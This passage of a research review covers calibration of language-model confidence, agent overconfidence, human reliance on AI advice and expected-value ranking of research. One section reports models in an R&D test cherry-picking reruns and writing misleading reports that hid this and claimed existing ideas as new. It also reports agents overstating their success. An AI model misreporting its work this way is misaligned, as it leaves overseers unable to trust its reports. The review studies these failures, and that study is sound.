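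Such a test would have to be large, because strong models make few confident errors on questions they can mostly answer. It would need about 2,300 confident answers from each version to detect a drop from 2% to 1% in the share that are wrong. The answer key would also need an error rate well below 1%, or mistakes in the key would hide the difference.

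## Does better calibration hold up in long answers, agent work and human use?

Models can learn to attach fairly well-calibrated confidence to each sentence of a long factual answer. The gains are less consistent in agent work, and there is little evidence so far that better-calibrated confidence helps people make better decisions.

### Confidence for each claim or sentence

A biography can contain 30 factual claims. If each has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the biography has a 21% chance of containing no errors. A single confidence score for the whole answer would be low for nearly every long text, and it wouldn't help readers decide which claims to check.

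The smallest units into which researchers divide an answer are atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1868 and won two Nobel Prizes" contains three claims, about her birthplace, her birth year and her prizes. The year is wrong and should be 1867. Usually a language model splits the text into claims, and a model then checks each claim against evidence such as a Wikipedia page. Researchers can then measure calibration over claims just as they do over short answers, but the splitting adds model calls to every answer.

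Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, avoid the splitting by scoring whole sentences. Their models write a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence, in the same pass as the text. Training with reinforcement learning works as follows:

1. The model writes a long answer about a person, place or product, with a score after each sentence.
2. A checker model compares each sentence with web pages on the subject and gives it a factuality score from 0 to 10.
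3. Both scores are divided by 10, giving confidence c and factuality f, and the model earns a reward based on the average of f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c) over its sentences.

This is log loss with the sign reversed, except that f can also give partial credit. The Curie sentence might get 7 out of 10, because two of its three claims are true. A confidence of 7 can therefore mean either a 70% chance that the sentence is true or near certainty that it is mostly true. This ambiguity makes a confident error harder to define than in a short answer.

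As with short answers, log loss alone does not reward accuracy. The researchers added rewards for informativeness and format, and found that the answers kept their length and accuracy.

They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair had the same sentences, but one had GPT-4o's factuality scores and the other had random wrong scores. Training made the model more likely to produce the text with GPT-4o's scores. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. The trained models scored fixed texts, so differences in their own writing don't affect the comparison. ECE here is adapted to factuality scores, and the rank correlation is between confidence and factuality.

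| Method | ECE, familiar kind of subject | Rank correlation | ECE, biographies | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.060 | 0.09 | 0.241 | 0.01 |
| LUQ (agreement between samples) | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.295 | 0.64 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.152 | 0.51 | 0.258 | 0.56 |
| LoVeC, reinforcement learning | 0.025 | 0.57 | 0.042 | 0.65 |
| LoVeC, DPO | 0.050 | 0.60 | 0.073 | 0.66 |

The untrained model has a low ECE on familiar subjects, but its confidence barely distinguishes true sentences from false ones. LoVeC fixes this, but it ranks sentences only slightly better than LUQ does, and rescaling LUQ's scores might have closed much of the gap in ECE. LoVeC has a clearer advantage in speed. It processed a test set of 792 subjects about 20 times as fast as LUQ because it doesn't need extra samples. Combining the two signals raised the rank correlation by about 5 points on average,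 so sampling is still useful.

Reinforcement learning also taught the model to treat the scores as a scale. After one false sentence, its most likely scores were 2, 3, 4 and 5, in that order. For the model trained only with fine-tuning, the most likely score was 0, followed by 10.

These results cover two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and facts that a checker can look up. A checker may also mark a true claim as false if the evidence doesn't mention it. The method has not yet been tested on arguments, forecasts or plans, where the answer can't be looked up.

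### Small errors over many steps

An agent that edits a program or books a trip may take 20 steps. If each has a 98% chance of success and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.98²⁰ = 0.67

The agent fails a third of the tasks, even though it could state 98% confidence at every step and be perfectly calibrated. A filter that stops the agent when its confidence drops below 90% would never stop it.

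However, independence between steps is a poor assumption. If each step of a 20-step task succeeds in 98% of runs, the failures could all occur in the same 2% of runs, and the agent would complete 98% of tasks. If every failure occurred in a different run, it would complete only 60%. Lin and colleagues prove that the success rates of individual steps don't determine the success rate of the task, using two steps that depend on one coin flip. Each step has a 50% chance of success. The task also has a 50% chance if both steps succeed on heads, but it always fails if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives 25% in both cases.

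Lin and colleagues note that early errors tend to cause later ones, so failures cluster and multiplying the steps' success rates underestimates the chance that a run succeeds. This holds when the rates are averages over real runs. The exact calculation multiplies each step's chance of success given that every earlier step succeeded. If the 98% comes from runs with no earlier errors, 67% is correct. Developers therefore need to check which runs the 98% comes from before they multiply it. Even then, the product is the chance of a run with no errors, and an agent that notices and undoes a mistake can still finish the task.

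Errors that lead to further errors seem to be common. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates, from a manual reading of failed runs, that something like this pattern occurs in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation). The estimates are rough because judging whether a step was correct is partly subjective.

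Developers can avoid the multiplication by training step confidence against the final outcome. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) does this on ALFWorld. The agent attempts each task several times, and a proper scoring rule compares its confidence at every step with whether that attempt succeeded. ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the success rate did not drop. But the agent mostly learned which tasks it would fail, which it could tell from the first step. It was much less able to tell failing attempts from successful ones at the same task. Its confidence therefore helps developers decide which tasks to hand to a person, but gives little warning that a normally manageable task is going wrong.

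### Search and code affect confidence differently

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested how tools change a model's confidence in its wrong answers. They gave Qwen2.5-3B a search tool for factual questions or a code interpreter for mathematics, first through the prompt alone and then after reinforcement learning. The confidence figures cover only questions that the model got wrong in all three settings.

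| Questions and tool | Confidence when wrong: no tool | Tool, prompt only | Tool, after RL | Accuracy: no tool | Accuracy: tool, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 88% | 90% | 95% | 16% | 43% |
| HotpotQA, search | 86% | 91% | 97% | 19% | 27% |
| AIME 2024, code | 97% | 92% | 87% | 12% | 18% |
| MATH-500, code | 97% | 91% | 89% | 63% | 77% |

Using search raised models' confidence in wrong answers, while running code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues suggest that a failing program produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, which the model treats as support. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. They also tested each tool on only one type of question, so the type of question could account for part of the difference.

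Code hardly solves the problem, since a model that is 87% confident in its wrong answers is still badly overconfident. Search may do more good than harm overall, since it cut wrong answers on Natural Questions from about 84 per 100 to 57. But the model was more confident in the wrong answers that remained, and the averages don't show whether the number given with more than 90% confidence rose or fell.

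The researchers then trained search agents with several rewards. The results for Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions make the case for RLCR less clear. RLCR sets the reward to correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence.

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.519 | 0.600 |
| RLCR | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| RLCR with a third of the penalty | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.313 | 0.677 |
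| MSCR | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.699 |

RLCR nearly halved accuracy, although it had kept accuracy close to that of correctness training in most short-answer tests. One possible reason is that it gives models little incentive to attempt hard questions. If a model has a 10% chance of being right and reports that honestly, its average reward is only 0.01 higher than for giving up. However, with a 7-billion-parameter model, RLCR raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 61% to 65%, while cutting it from 41% to 24% on a set of unfamiliar factual questions.

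MSCR (Margin-Separated Calibration Reward) is the researchers' own remedy. It pays

- right answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − c)²)
- wrong answer: −β₂c²

so that any right answer earns at least 1 and any wrong one at most 0. If the two weights both equal β, the expected reward for accurate confidence is p + βp², and the attempt with a 10% chance now earns more than 0.10. With equal weights, however, MSCR is just RLCR with a smaller penalty, multiplied by a constant, which would explain why the last two rows are so similar. With unequal weights, it no longer makes c = p the best policy.

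The error is still large after MSCR. On these questions, giving every answer a confidence of 45.5% would have produced a Brier score of 0.248, better than MSCR's 0.303. MSCR did beat a constant confidence on the unfamiliar questions (0.191 against 0.232). It also helped agents that use code, but their ECE on two AIME competitions stayed above 0.5.

### Agents that overstate their results

Users often see only an agent's final report. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that agents asked to judge their finished work greatly overestimated how often they had succeeded. In the worst case, Gemini predicted a 77% success rate when the actual rate was 22%. Asking agents to look for bugs in the work tended to give the best calibration, but they were still overconfident.

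Stronger agents have given misleading accounts of much longer projects. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research organisation Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. After adjustment for slower training, Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable's didn't improve performance.

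Both models' reports implied success, but the models had rerun nearly identical training runs and kept the better results, which makes a useless method look good through luck. If a method has no effect and results vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points better than average. The transcripts show that both models recognised the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable described some reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", yet its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also presented existing ideas as new.

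In this case, the model wrote down its doubt in its reasoning but left it out of the report. This differs somewhat from overconfidence on a trivia question, where the model may have no sign that it is wrong. Rewarding accurate stated confidence would help only if someone scored the report's claims against an independent check. Otherwise, training may favour persuasive reports.

Two newer models probably knew the human method from their training data, and their reports had similar problems. GPT-6 Astra built on a partial copy of that method without saying so, and Fable 5.1's main claimed novelty was a change that contributed little. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a later Epoch AI test on tasks from the organisation's own work, in which none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch AI's standard for employees. People still have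 to check such work, and checking takes longer when a report hides its weak points.

### What readers infer from wording and length

Readers have to infer a model's confidence from its text, and length misleads them. In a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length and wording of explanations. The shortest versions had about 9 words and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model.

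Readers had more confidence in the longer explanations but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the 9-word versions.

Wording that expressed the model's confidence helped more. Readers' confidence fell when a model wrote that it was "not sure" and rose when it wrote that it was "sure". The researchers then estimated the effect of always matching the wording to the model's token probabilities, by keeping only the ratings where the two already matched. For all three models tested, readers' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers reanalysed existing ratings, so nobody in the experiment used a model that consistently worded its answers this way.

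### Matching the wording to internal confidence

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to match the confidence they express to their internal confidence. They treat the consistency of a model's sampled answers as its internal confidence. The model first learns to follow each sentence with a confidence score that matches this consistency. Another model then turns the scores into phrases such as "probably" and edits the text to read naturally. Developers can change the phrases for a different audience without retraining the model.

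The reward combines this match with correctness, calibration to accuracy and format. The "metacognitive" addition asks the model to predict what share of its scores match. Where the match is already above average for the group, the training signal for it is multiplied by

1 + Z, where Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

A model that predicts 90% when the actual share is 50% gets a multiplier of 1.84, compared with 2 for a perfect prediction.

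The average match over ten sets of questions, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. Rewriting the scores as phrases kept nearly all the gain (0.82 and 0.83). GPT-5 reached 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to improve the match.

It is less clear how much the metacognitive part adds. Without the multiplier, Llama still reached 0.77, but Qwen fell to 0.51, below its score before training. The multiplier changes the weighting only modestly, so the very large difference for Qwen may partly reflect a training run that went badly.

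Faithful wording will still sound confident when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Human raters preferred the new phrasing to an earlier method's at least 95% of the time for naturalness, helpfulness, variety and fit to the context. The study didn't test whether readers relied on the right answers more often.

### When wrong advice is available

People can also protect themselves by declining to answer, but AI advice makes them much less likely to do so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each person answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo*. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In the versions with money at stake, a right answer earned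 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and declining cost nothing.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI available |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, live AI | 36% | 6% |
| 1b, prerecorded AI answers | 44% | 3% |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3, money at stake, with reminders | 41% | 8% |
| 4, advice shown automatically, no money | 35% | 1% |
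| 4, advice shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people with AI access answered 9.2% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for those without it, so they must have given up some answers they would otherwise have got right. The second experiment also measured confidence, which AI access raised from 30 to 76 out of 100.

Financial incentives helped a little in the third experiment, reducing requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and raising accuracy among people with AI access from 11% to 16%. Based on the reported averages, those people would still have lost about 6 cents per question, compared with half a cent for people without AI.

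It may have been reasonable for these participants to trust the AI, because its advice is usually better than a guess about a film and nothing told them that these questions were exceptions. The experiments therefore exaggerate how badly people judge AI in general, but they show well what happens when a confident error reaches someone who would otherwise have said "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues didn't vary how certain the advice sounded, so hedged answers might have left more participants willing to say they didn't know.

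### How much of the gain reaches the decision?

In the one direct test here, wording that matched the model's confidence improved people's judgement of the model but not the accuracy of their own answers. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves after reading the model's answers. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they could tell that the model's answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. They were right 33% of the time on those questions, while the model was right 39% of the time.

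An example with invented numbers shows the loss. Suppose a model gives 20 wrong answers, all with high confidence, and training makes it express doubt about 10 of them. If readers check five of those 10 and find the right answer for four, the number of wrong decisions falls only from 20 to 16. If readers cannot check and must choose an answer, the number may stay at 20.

Better calibration should help most where a program acts on the confidence directly, for example by sending every doubtful answer to a reviewer who can look it up. All 10 answers would then reach the reviewer, along with any right answers that fell below the threshold. For people reading a chatbot's reply, the benefit depends on whether they can check the answer or decline to use it, and whether they do. Developers shouldn't assume that a lower ECE means fewer bad decisions until they have measured the decisions.

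## How can research directions be compared by expected value?

The expected value of a research direction is the average benefit it would bring, counting the chance that it fails. For research on confident errors, the formula is

expected value = probability of success × confident errors avoided × harm per error × probability of adoption × share that would not have happened anyway

Dividing by the cost gives the expected benefit per dollar. "Confident errors avoided" means the errors a working method would prevent if developers used it. The probability of adoption is the chance that they use it, given that it works. The last factor removes benefits that someone else would have produced without the project.

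The table compares two invented projects.

| | Refinement | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 50% | 10% |
| Confident errors avoided | 10 million | 20 million |
| Harm per error | $2 | $2 |
| Probability of adoption | 60% | 40% |
| Share that would not have happened anyway | 10% | 70% |
| Cost | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected benefit per dollar | $0.60 | $1.12 |

The long shot is a fifth as likely to succeed, but its expected benefit is almost twice as high, mainly because few other people would do the work.

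A research project deserves credit only for benefits that would not have happened without it. If a method stays useful for five years, but a company would have developed it one year later anyway, the project deserves credit for only one year in five, or 20%. Commercial incentives can make this share very small. In 2020 the AI researcher Critch gave ten research areas "entirely subjective" scores. Critch rated robustness to new conditions 3 out of 10 for neglect and expected this to fall to 1 by 2030, because companies must make their systems robust to sell them. Companies also have a reason to work on calibration, since customers want to know which answers to trust.

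The formula should also subtract the cost of side effects. Steering Gemma 3 27B from high to low confidence prevented 29 wrong answers per 100 questions but lost 30 right ones. If each wrong answer costs $2 and each lost right answer costs $1, the net benefit per 100 questions is $28 instead of $58. The formula should subtract the cost of extra computing too.

### When multiplying is legitimate

Multiplying the factors gives the right answer only if each is averaged over only the cases where the earlier ones hold. Suppose a successful project is equally likely to produce a weak or a strong method. The weak method would prevent 1 million errors and has a 10% chance of adoption, while the strong one would prevent 9 million and has a 90% chance. Multiplying the two averages gives 5 million × 50% = 2.5 million errors avoided. The correct figure is higher, at 4.1 million, because developers are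 more likely to adopt the method that prevents more errors.

Funders often use a coarser version of the formula, the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the funder Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in 2014. The EA Forum's *ITN framework* lists Cotton-Barratt's definitions:

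- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

The units cancel, so the product is the good done per extra dollar. For example, suppose that solving a problem completely would be worth $100 million, that funders now spend $5 million a year on it, and that doubling the spending would solve 10% of the problem. Importance is then $1 million per percentage point of the problem solved, tractability is 0.1, and an extra dollar increases resources by 1/50,000 of a percent, so the product is $2 of benefit per extra dollar.

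Importance corresponds to errors avoided times harm per error, and tractability mostly to the probability of success. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, treats a 10% chance of solving a whole problem as equal to certainly solving 10% of it. The framework has no separate term for adoption, so users must include it in one of the other factors.

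Neglectedness overlaps with the share that would not have happened anyway, but it also reflects diminishing returns, since researchers tend to take the best opportunities first. A direct estimate of what an extra million dollars would achieve already accounts for existing spending, so multiplying it by neglectedness would count that spending twice.

Neglectedness is a poor guide when returns don't diminish. If a decisive experiment costs $5 million and a half-size version would show nothing, the last dollars are worth more than the first. The EA Forum entry describes a variant for such cases that replaces neglectedness with "leverage", a measure of how existing work changes the value of additional work.

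80,000 Hours uses logarithmic scores, where two extra points mean ten times as much, so users must add the scores instead of multiplying them as they would the underlying quantities. Suppose one direction scores 8 for importance and 2 for neglectedness, and another scores 5 for both, with equal tractability. Their sums are equal, so they are equally valuable. Multiplying the scores would give 16 and 25 and wrongly favour the second.

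### How experts have rated calibration research

In the 2022 forum post that advised against the Brier score, Hendrycks and a co-author rated research areas by how much they could reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. They gave "interpretable uncertainty", which includes calibration, these ratings out of 3:

- Importance: 2. They compared a model's confidence to the dials in a chemical plant. If the dials are badly calibrated, operators may learn to ignore them and miss a warning.
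- Neglectedness: 1. Many people already worked on it, perhaps three times as many as on detecting unusual inputs. They considered calibration against deliberate attacks highly neglected, along with new ways of expressing uncertainty, such as conditional forecasts.
- Tractability: 2. Researchers had well-defined tasks ready to start and were making progress.

They also thought calibration research met their condition of not making models more capable, because many methods adjust the confidence of a fixed model.

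These ratings shouldn't be multiplied. Detecting unusual inputs got a 2 for neglectedness, and the difference between a 1 and a 2 represented about a threefold difference in the number of researchers. Multiplying the ratings would treat it as a twofold difference.

The post lists two criticisms of the area, which its authors didn't necessarily share. The first is that calibration helps human operators but doesn't directly make a model less dangerous. This criticism is weaker when a program, not a person, acts on the model's confidence. The second is that many of the benefits are indirect, and funders should support only work with direct effects. Funders can handle this better with the expected-value formula than by excluding indirect work, because they can give indirect benefits a lower probability.

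O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, produced a more detailed ranking. They listed 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Only 53 did so, between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the fields they knew and said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, on a scale from 1 to 5:

- Importance: solving the area's core problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact.
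- Tractability: an additional $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question. They ranked the other 76 by average importance times average tractability.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Product | Raters per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence of new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
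| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 7–8 |
| 14 | Evaluation methodology and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.40 | 14–15 |
| 35 | Uncertainty quantification | 3.75 | 3.75 | 14.06 | 4 |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 6–7 |

The survey category closest to calibration research is uncertainty quantification, which included methods to "estimate and calibrate model confidence". Communicating uncertainty was instead part of transparency, which ranked 29th, and tests that give credit for abstaining would fit under evaluation methodology. The survey therefore can't be used to rank particular calibration methods.

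The definition of severe harm probably lowered the score for uncertainty quantification. Most confident errors cause small losses, such as a missed benefit payment or a wasted afternoon. A billion such errors a year at $20 each would total $20 billion, which is above the threshold. But the question is unclear about whether the damage has to come from a single event, and raters may have thought mainly of catastrophes. Several of the top-ranked directions were evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

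The importance question also measures agreement rather than the size of the benefit, so an area that would prevent $20 billion of damage and one that would prevent $20 trillion could both get a 5. The score leaves out the probability of adoption because the question is conditional on someone implementing the solutions.

The rank of uncertainty quantification is very unreliable because the area had only four raters. If one rater had scored it a point higher on both questions, its product would have been 16 and it would have tied for 19th. If one had scored it a point lower on both, it would have ranked about 50th. Small samples also make extreme averages more likely. Four of the top five areas and all of the bottom three had only three or four raters per question.

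Multiplying agreement scores makes the ranking depend on another arbitrary choice, the number at which the scale starts. Access control has averages of 4.75 and 2.75, so its product is 13.06, which ranks it above tamper-proofing, with averages of 3.57 and 3.57 and a product of 12.76. If the same answers were scored from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the products would be 6.56 and 6.61, and the order would reverse. The ranking is useful for spotting large differences but not for choosing between directions with similar scores.

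Respondents may also have favoured their own fields. O'Brien and colleagues recruited many of them by contacting researchers who had published in each area, and they couldn't check for this bias because the survey was anonymous.

A ranking of research projects by importance alone is a poor guide to spending. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), 14 workshop participants scored possible projects in AI security, and seven more experts rated how difficult the projects would be. Only two projects ranked in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. The project ranked most important, a national deterrence strategy, was not in the top ten for cost-effectiveness.

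Other groups have consulted more people about broader questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out priorities from discussions among more than 100 contributors. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts but ranked risks instead of research directions.

### When to pay for more information

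Experts in the 2025 survey disagreed strongly about the importance of feature and circuit analysis, the study of a model's internal components. Their ratings had a variance of 2.95, compared with 0.44 for evaluation methodology. The average rating of 3.43 may therefore combine the views of one group that thinks the work is very important and another that thinks it hardly matters. Before spending heavily on an area like this, it may be worth paying to find out which group is right.

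Decision analysts call the expected gain from learning something before a choice the value of information. Health economists use it to decide which medical studies to fund. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, distinguish three versions:

- The expected value of perfect information is the gain from removing all uncertainty.
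- The expected value of partial perfect information is the gain from learning one factor exactly, such as the probability of adoption.
- The expected value of sample information is the gain from a particular study, which leaves some uncertainty.

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects. Project A yields a benefit of 10. Project B yields 30 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing, so its expected benefit is 7.5. Without more information, the funder should choose A.

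Now suppose the funder could learn for certain whether B would work. A quarter of the time the answer would be yes, and the funder would choose B and get 30. Otherwise the funder would choose A and get 10. The expected benefit is

0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 10 = 15

Perfect information is therefore worth 15 − 10 = 5. *Cost-effectiveness of a cardiac output-guided haemodynamic therapy algorithm in high-risk patients*, a study of care during surgery, describes the value of perfect information as the most a decision-maker would pay for further research.

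A real pilot study can be wrong. Suppose it gives the right result 80% of the time, whether or not B would work. The chance of a positive result is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35.

| Pilot result | Chance of this result | Chance that B works | Expected benefit of B | Best choice | Expected benefit of best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 35% | 57% | 17.1 | B | 17.1 |
| Negative | 65% | 8% | 2.3 | A | 10 |

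The expected benefit with the pilot is 0.35 × 17.1 + 0.65 × 10 = 12.5. The pilot is therefore worth 2.5, and the funder should run it if it costs less than that.

Information has value in this calculation only if it could change the decision. A pilot that was right only 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because even after a positive result, B would have a one-in-three chance of working and an expected benefit of 10, no better than A.

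The value also grows with the number of people who can use the result. Jackson and colleagues multiply the benefit per patient by the number of patients the decision affects. If five funders faced the same choice between A and B and could all see the pilot's result, the pilot would be worth 12.5 to them in total. This is a good reason to publish pilot studies, including those that fail.

### False precision

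A figure such as $1.12 per dollar is much less exact than it looks. If the true values of three factors could each be up to three times higher or lower than the central estimates, and the errors are independent, the product could easily be almost seven times too high or too low. The long shot appears less than twice as valuable as the refinement, so we can't tell which is better from the calculation alone.

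80,000 Hours is similarly cautious about its own scores. It is reasonably confident that one problem ranks above another only when their scores differ by at least four points, a factor of 100. It treats a difference of three points or less, about a factor of 30, as a close call.

One remedy is to give ranges instead of single numbers. In Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for each factor from its plausible range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. Jackson and colleagues used this method to estimate how many strokes would be prevented each year by halving air pollution from transport, and got a 95% interval of 118 to 806. The range is wide, but it lies entirely above zero, so someone who only needed to know whether the policy would prevent strokes would not need a more precise estimate.

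Sensitivity analysis shows which uncertainty matters most by changing one factor at a time and checking whether the decision changes. The table does this for the invented long shot, whose rival is worth $0.60 per dollar.

| Factor | Low and high values | Long shot's benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 3% and 30% | $0.34 and $3.36 |
| Confident errors avoided | 10 million and 40 million | $0.56 and $2.24 |
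| Probability of adoption | 20% and 60% | $0.56 and $1.68 |
| Share that would not have happened anyway | 40% and 90% | $0.64 and $1.44 |

The long shot's probability of success has the largest effect on the comparison, and the refinement becomes the better choice if that probability is below about 5%. A pilot should therefore test whether the method works before anyone studies how many developers would use it. Harm per error isn't in the table because it is the same for both projects, so it doesn't affect which is better. It does affect whether either is worth funding, since at $1 per error the long shot would return only $0.56 per dollar.

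Changing one factor at a time can mislead when the factors are correlated. A method that prevents more errors is also more likely to be adopted, so an analyst should vary those two factors together. Jackson and colleagues did this with the four numbers describing how pollution affects stroke risk.

How an analyst divides the field can also bias the comparison. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones, as when malaria is compared with global health. Comparing one promising calibration method with all of interpretability research would have the same flaw.

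### Correlated bets

Research projects often depend on a shared assumption. *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, the Future of Life Institute's interview with Cotton-Barratt from about 2017, gives the example of years of work on making neural networks safe, which could be wasted if advanced AI turned out to use a different design. Several calibration methods rely on a model's answers varying when it is unsure, so they would all fail on errors that the model repeats every time.

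Suppose two projects each have a 20% chance of preventing the same million errors. The chance that at least one succeeds is 36% if their outcomes are independent, but only 20% if they always succeed or fail together. Adding their expected values amounts to assuming a 40% chance, which is too high in both cases because a second success prevents no further errors.

Funders should compare whole portfolios as well as single projects. 80,000 Hours recommends that people in a large group spread out over several problems rather than all work on the top-ranked one. A second project that rests on the same assumption as the first may be worth less than a lower-ranked project that rests on a different one.

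### Effects that could be harmful

Research can also make things worse, and a scale from 1 to 5 cannot record a negative effect. One respondent to the 2025 survey worried that research in the top-ranked area, forecasting new capabilities, could also help developers build more dangerous systems. Calibration research risks leading people to check less, as they did when Villavicencio and colleagues showed them an uncertainty score for each reasoning step.

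The formula can account for harm if "errors avoided" can be negative. Suppose a method has a 70% chance of preventing 10,000 harmful decisions and a 30% chance of causing 15,000. Its expected benefit is 7,000 − 4,500 = 2,500 harmful decisions prevented. Leaving out the bad outcome would make the method look almost three times as good. A small trial that measured people's decisions could be very valuable, because it might stop developers from deploying a harmful method widely.

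### Rare large successes

Expected value multiplies the benefit of a success by its probability, so a 1% chance of preventing 100 million errors counts the same as certainly preventing 1 million. But people can rarely tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, and that difference changes the result tenfold.

Using typical values instead of averages also undervalues long shots. If three independent factors could each be three times higher or lower than their midpoints, the average of their product is about twice the product of the midpoints, because tripling a factor raises it by more than dividing it by three lowers it.

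Survey questions can add to the bias. The 2025 survey asked about the progress $10 million could produce in two years, which put slower and more expensive research at a disadvantage. O'Brien and colleagues therefore listed important but less tractable areas separately. One was eliciting latent knowledge, the study of how to recover information that a model contains but doesn't output. It scored 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability.

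A funder can set aside part of a budget for long shots and pay for them in stages. If ten independent projects each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. The funder can use cheap pilots to find out which projects deserve more money. In the earlier example, Project B was a worse choice than Project A until a positive result made it the better one.

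## How do the main research directions for reducing confident errors compare?

Tests in agent work and with human readers look like the best use of additional research funding, followed by benchmarks that penalise confident errors. Their lead is small, and changing one or two doubtful assumptions reorders most of the ranking.

The table compares six directions. The second column contains measurements, while every percentage and dollar figure in the columns after it is a judgement, with a plausible range in brackets.

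- "Transfers" is the chance that the reported gain holds for leading models on unfamiliar tasks.
- "Adopted" is the chance that major developers or their customers use the method within about three years, if the gain holds.
- "Additional" is the share of the benefit that nobody else would have produced anyway, so a neglected direction has a high share.
- "Cost" is the price of a research programme big enough to give a clear answer.

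| Direction | Effect already reported | Transfers | Adopted | Additional | Cost, $ million | Main possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that penalise confident errors and control for accuracy | Stating a 1-point penalty raised four models' scores by 0.03 to 0.20 per question | 60% (40–80) | 40% (15–65) | 40% (20–60) | 1 (0.5–2) | Models abstain too much, or developers tune them to the test |
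| RL with rewards that can't be gamed, after CalibSFT | With at most 10% errors, an 8B model could answer 63% of mathematics questions instead of 31% | 40% (15–60) | 50% (25–75) | 30% (10–50) | 2 (1–5) | Lost accuracy on hard questions |
| Sampling and cross-model checks | Two samples plus stated confidence raised AUROC in mathematics from 0.71 to 0.84 | 80% (65–90) | 30% (15–50) | 15% (5–30) | 0.5 (0.2–1) | False reassurance when samples or models share an error |
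| Probes as error detectors | AUROC of 0.77 to 0.92 on popular misconceptions, against 0.58 for semantic entropy | 40% (20–60) | 40% (20–60) | 30% (15–50) | 1 (0.5–2) | Training on the signal makes it stop working |
| Causal study and correction | Steering cut one small model's ECE from 0.57 to 0.02, but rescaling cut it to 0.01 | 15% (5–30) | 30% (10–50) | 60% (40–80) | 2 (1–5) | Confidence falls on right answers too |
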